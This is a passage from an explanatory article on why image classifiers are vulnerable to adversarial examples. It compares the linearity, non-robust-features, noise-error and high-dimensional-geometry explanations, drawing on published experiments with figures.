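With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the ordinary networks. The CLIP figure is slightly higher than a million independent samples should give, so that calculation must have differed somehow. The individual variances also agree with those of uniform noise, which has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, in every direction. The variances for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks form a narrow peak around 0.1.

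The estimate of 130,000 dimensions therefore depends mostly on the starting points. Sampling the same set differently would give a very different result. For example, the set also contains photographs of cats that the network confidently labels "cat", and photographs of one class have a ratio of only about 20. A fairer method might take a long random walk inside the class set, so that each sample no longer depended on where it began.

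The measurement does establish that a small change turns almost any noise image into one the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014 on CIFAR-10, where a single gradient step from random noise produced the chosen class 75% of the time on average, and 25% of the time for airplane, the hardest class. Salvatore and colleagues also started their search from photographs, with "truck" as the target, and needed slightly smaller changes than from noise. This result is relevant to ordinary attacks, which start from photographs, and it doesn't depend on the dimension estimate.

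Robust networks may also have lower ratios simply because the search has to move further and adds large changes in a few directions that many samples share. Suppose the search adds a variance of 10 in each of ten directions to CIFAR-10 noise. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the participation ratio falls from 3,072 to about 122, but the samples still vary in the other 3,062 directions exactly as before. The correlation between dimension and distance may then reflect little more than the larger changes that robust networks require.

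The 90% threshold also makes the search go further on robust networks, even if their labels change just as easily. Robust networks typically give the correct class of a photograph a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary ones often exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search, mostly for robust networks, and this could also affect the samples.

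The networks' robust accuracies come from *RobustBench* and are for untargeted attacks, whereas the distances are to one chosen class at high confidence. These two measures can differ widely, as with the husky and the malamute. All the evidence is also correlational, because adversarial training could cause both the robustness and the lower ratios, and nobody had trained these networks to have smaller class sets. Training them that way without adversarial examples, then attacking them, would test much more directly whether the dimension matters.

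### Many small effects that add up

The oldest of the main rival explanations needs no assumption about class sets. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, each in the direction that helps, changes the score by

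ε · m · n.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, random changes move the score by only about ε · m · √n, where ε is the size of each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. An Inception-sized picture has 268,203 values. With weights of size 0.001 per grey level, changing every value by one level moves the score by about 268 if the attacker chooses the directions and by about 0.5 if they are random.

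The main evidence for linearity was that a one-step attack, which would be exact for a linear model, also works on deep networks. It made one digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of its test images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further along the same direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the label stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. Linearity would also explain why some attacks transfer between models, if different models learn similar weights from the same data. When the digit classifier and a simple linear classifier both mislabeled an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

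*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are made of many linear pieces, and the paper's method finds every piece that a straight line through image space crosses. If the linear explanation held exactly, a picture and its one-step adversarial version would lie on the same piece. On small networks for digits and CIFAR-10, the line between them crossed many pieces, usually more than a random line of the same length did. The gradients along that line differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines, although Goodfellow and colleagues had expected resistance to come from less linear models.

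This rules out the strict version of the argument but not the arithmetic behind it. A gradient can vary a lot and still have a component that points the same way throughout, and the effect of even a weak component adds up over 268,203 values. But linearity explains targeted attacks poorly, since a single step rarely reaches a chosen label on Inception v3. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a different geometric account, in which class boundaries are tilted relative to the real pictures and so pass close to them in directions where the pictures hardly vary.

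### Evidence that people don't see

Linearity explains how small effects add up, but not why the network's weights favour those effects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the faint patterns are real evidence about the class. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation with a small change to the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns such features whether or not a person could see them.

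Their key experiment turned targeted attacks into training data:

1. They took each training picture, chose a random target class, and altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label.
2. They relabelled the picture with the target. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now carry the label "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

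The training labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. It can only have learned to recognise cats from the faint changes that had caused pictures of dogs and other things to be classified as cats.

The attack might leak a little visible evidence for the target into the picture, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment in which the new label depended on the old one. For example, every dog became a "cat", so visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell only to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version.

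Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same faint features should misclassify pictures after the same changes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures that had been altered using a ResNet-50 and relabelled. The architectures that learned most from these pictures also misclassified the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often.

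Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Such bugs could explain why a targeted example often works on the surrogate and on no other network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects more broadly that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just how to predict one set of labels.

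Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features wouldn't explain why a robust network's whole class set shrinks to fewer dimensions. This objection depends on the accuracy of the dimension estimates. If the lower ratios come from larger changes in a few shared directions, we would expect them from a network that has stopped using faint features and now relies on visible ones.

### Ordinary errors in noise

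In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether it is surprising that adversarial examples are so close to the original images. Networks also misclassify images with random noise, and these mistakes imply that a class boundary is nearby.

Suppose the boundary is flat, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part also has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, the boundary must lie at a distance of

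σ · k(μ),

where k(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. It is 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 52 for an Inception-sized one. On the larger picture, an attacker can therefore reach the boundary with a change more than 200 times shorter than the noise, even though the boundary is not unusual.

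Ford and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, among other networks. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction. In one targeted example, an ImageNet network gave the label "miniature poodle" to 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture. The formula predicted a distance of 0.25 to that label, and a targeted attack found it at 0.19. An untargeted attack found "indri", a lemur, at 0.024, so a label that turns up in noise needn't be the nearest one.

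They also tested several failed defences, including the denoiser and the random resizing from the 2017 competition, and none improved accuracy in noise. This simple test would have given some warning that the defences only hid the gradients. But robustness to noise and robustness to attacks don't always go together. One adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small attacks without doing better in noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did much worse than an ordinary one under a severe change of contrast (55% accuracy against 85%). The larger gap is that the explanation predicts how close an adversarial example should be once a network makes errors in noise, but not why the network makes those errors.

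### Stable to chance, brittle to an attacker

A later experiment, in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), appears at first to contradict Ford and colleagues. The researchers took 20,480 ImageNet validation pictures and attacked the ones that VGG19 and ResNet50 classified correctly. The untargeted attack moved each picture in a straight line along the gradient at the original, and they recorded the shortest distance at which the label changed. For each vulnerable picture, they then tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the successful attack.

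| Network | Correct pictures the attack could mislabel | Of these, mislabelled by any of 2,000 random changes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 97.1% | 1.4% |
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 2.5% |

A tester who relied on random changes would have judged both networks very stable. Sutton and colleagues explain this with a flat boundary at distance a from the picture. If the random change comes from a ball of radius b around the picture, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

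½ · (1 − a²/b²)^(n/2).

For b = 10a and the 150,528 values in each picture, this probability is about 1 in 10³²⁹. A random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one that matters.

The two studies are compatible because they used noise of very different sizes. For images with 150,528 values, the formula of Ford and colleagues implies that random noise must be about 167 times as long as the best attack to cause a 1% error rate. Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times as long as the best attack. The same flat boundary therefore predicts both the errors in heavy noise and the near-perfect stability in light noise.

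Assuming a flat boundary even predicts too much stability. It puts the odds that a random change alters a picture's label at 1 in 10³²⁹, yet 1.4% and 2.5% of pictures changed label. Real boundaries curve, and an attack that follows a single straight line can easily miss the nearest boundary. If the true distance was about a twelfth of what the attack found, a flat boundary would give roughly one error in 2,000 random changes.

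The studies disagree about training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it made networks moderately more robust to attack. In CIFAR-10 tests by Sutton and colleagues, it hardly reduced the share of pictures open to attack, and heavy noise lowered accuracy considerably. Successful attacks did involve somewhat larger changes to the pictures, but this may be because the less accurate networks misclassified the most fragile pictures even without an attack, which removed them from the test.

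### Why choosing the label costs little extra

The geometry of noise also suggests why an attacker can reach a chosen label almost as easily as just any wrong one. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for regions of any shape. If a share μ (below one half) of a picture's noisy copies falls in a region, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within σ · k(μ) of that region, and a flat boundary is the worst case for the attacker.

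They apply the theorem to errors in general, but the region can also be a single target class. The distance grows very slowly as the class becomes rarer. It is 2.33σ for a class that covers one noisy copy in a hundred, 4.75σ for one in a million, and only about 21σ for one in 10¹⁰⁰. For a picture with 150,528 values, the noise is 388σ long. A target class can therefore be so rare that no one would ever see it in random noise, and still be close to most noisy pictures.

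*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* makes a similar argument for targeted attacks and tests it by shrinking the same photographs to different resolutions. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as resolution increased.

The difficulty is in getting from noise to photographs. The theorem covers noisy copies rather than the clean picture. Some proofs do cover clean pictures, but they assume that the pictures of a class spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. One such result puts the share of a class's pictures that are either already misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label at no less than

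1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

provided that the network gives the class less than half of the space. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.3%. But if the pictures of a class used only half the range of each colour value, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

Real photographs are much closer to the second case. The paper found that the share of image space that each class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so these proofs don't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for photographs. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution on every kind of network tested. It is not yet known whether this comes from the way photographs are distributed in a high-dimensional space or from the design of the networks.
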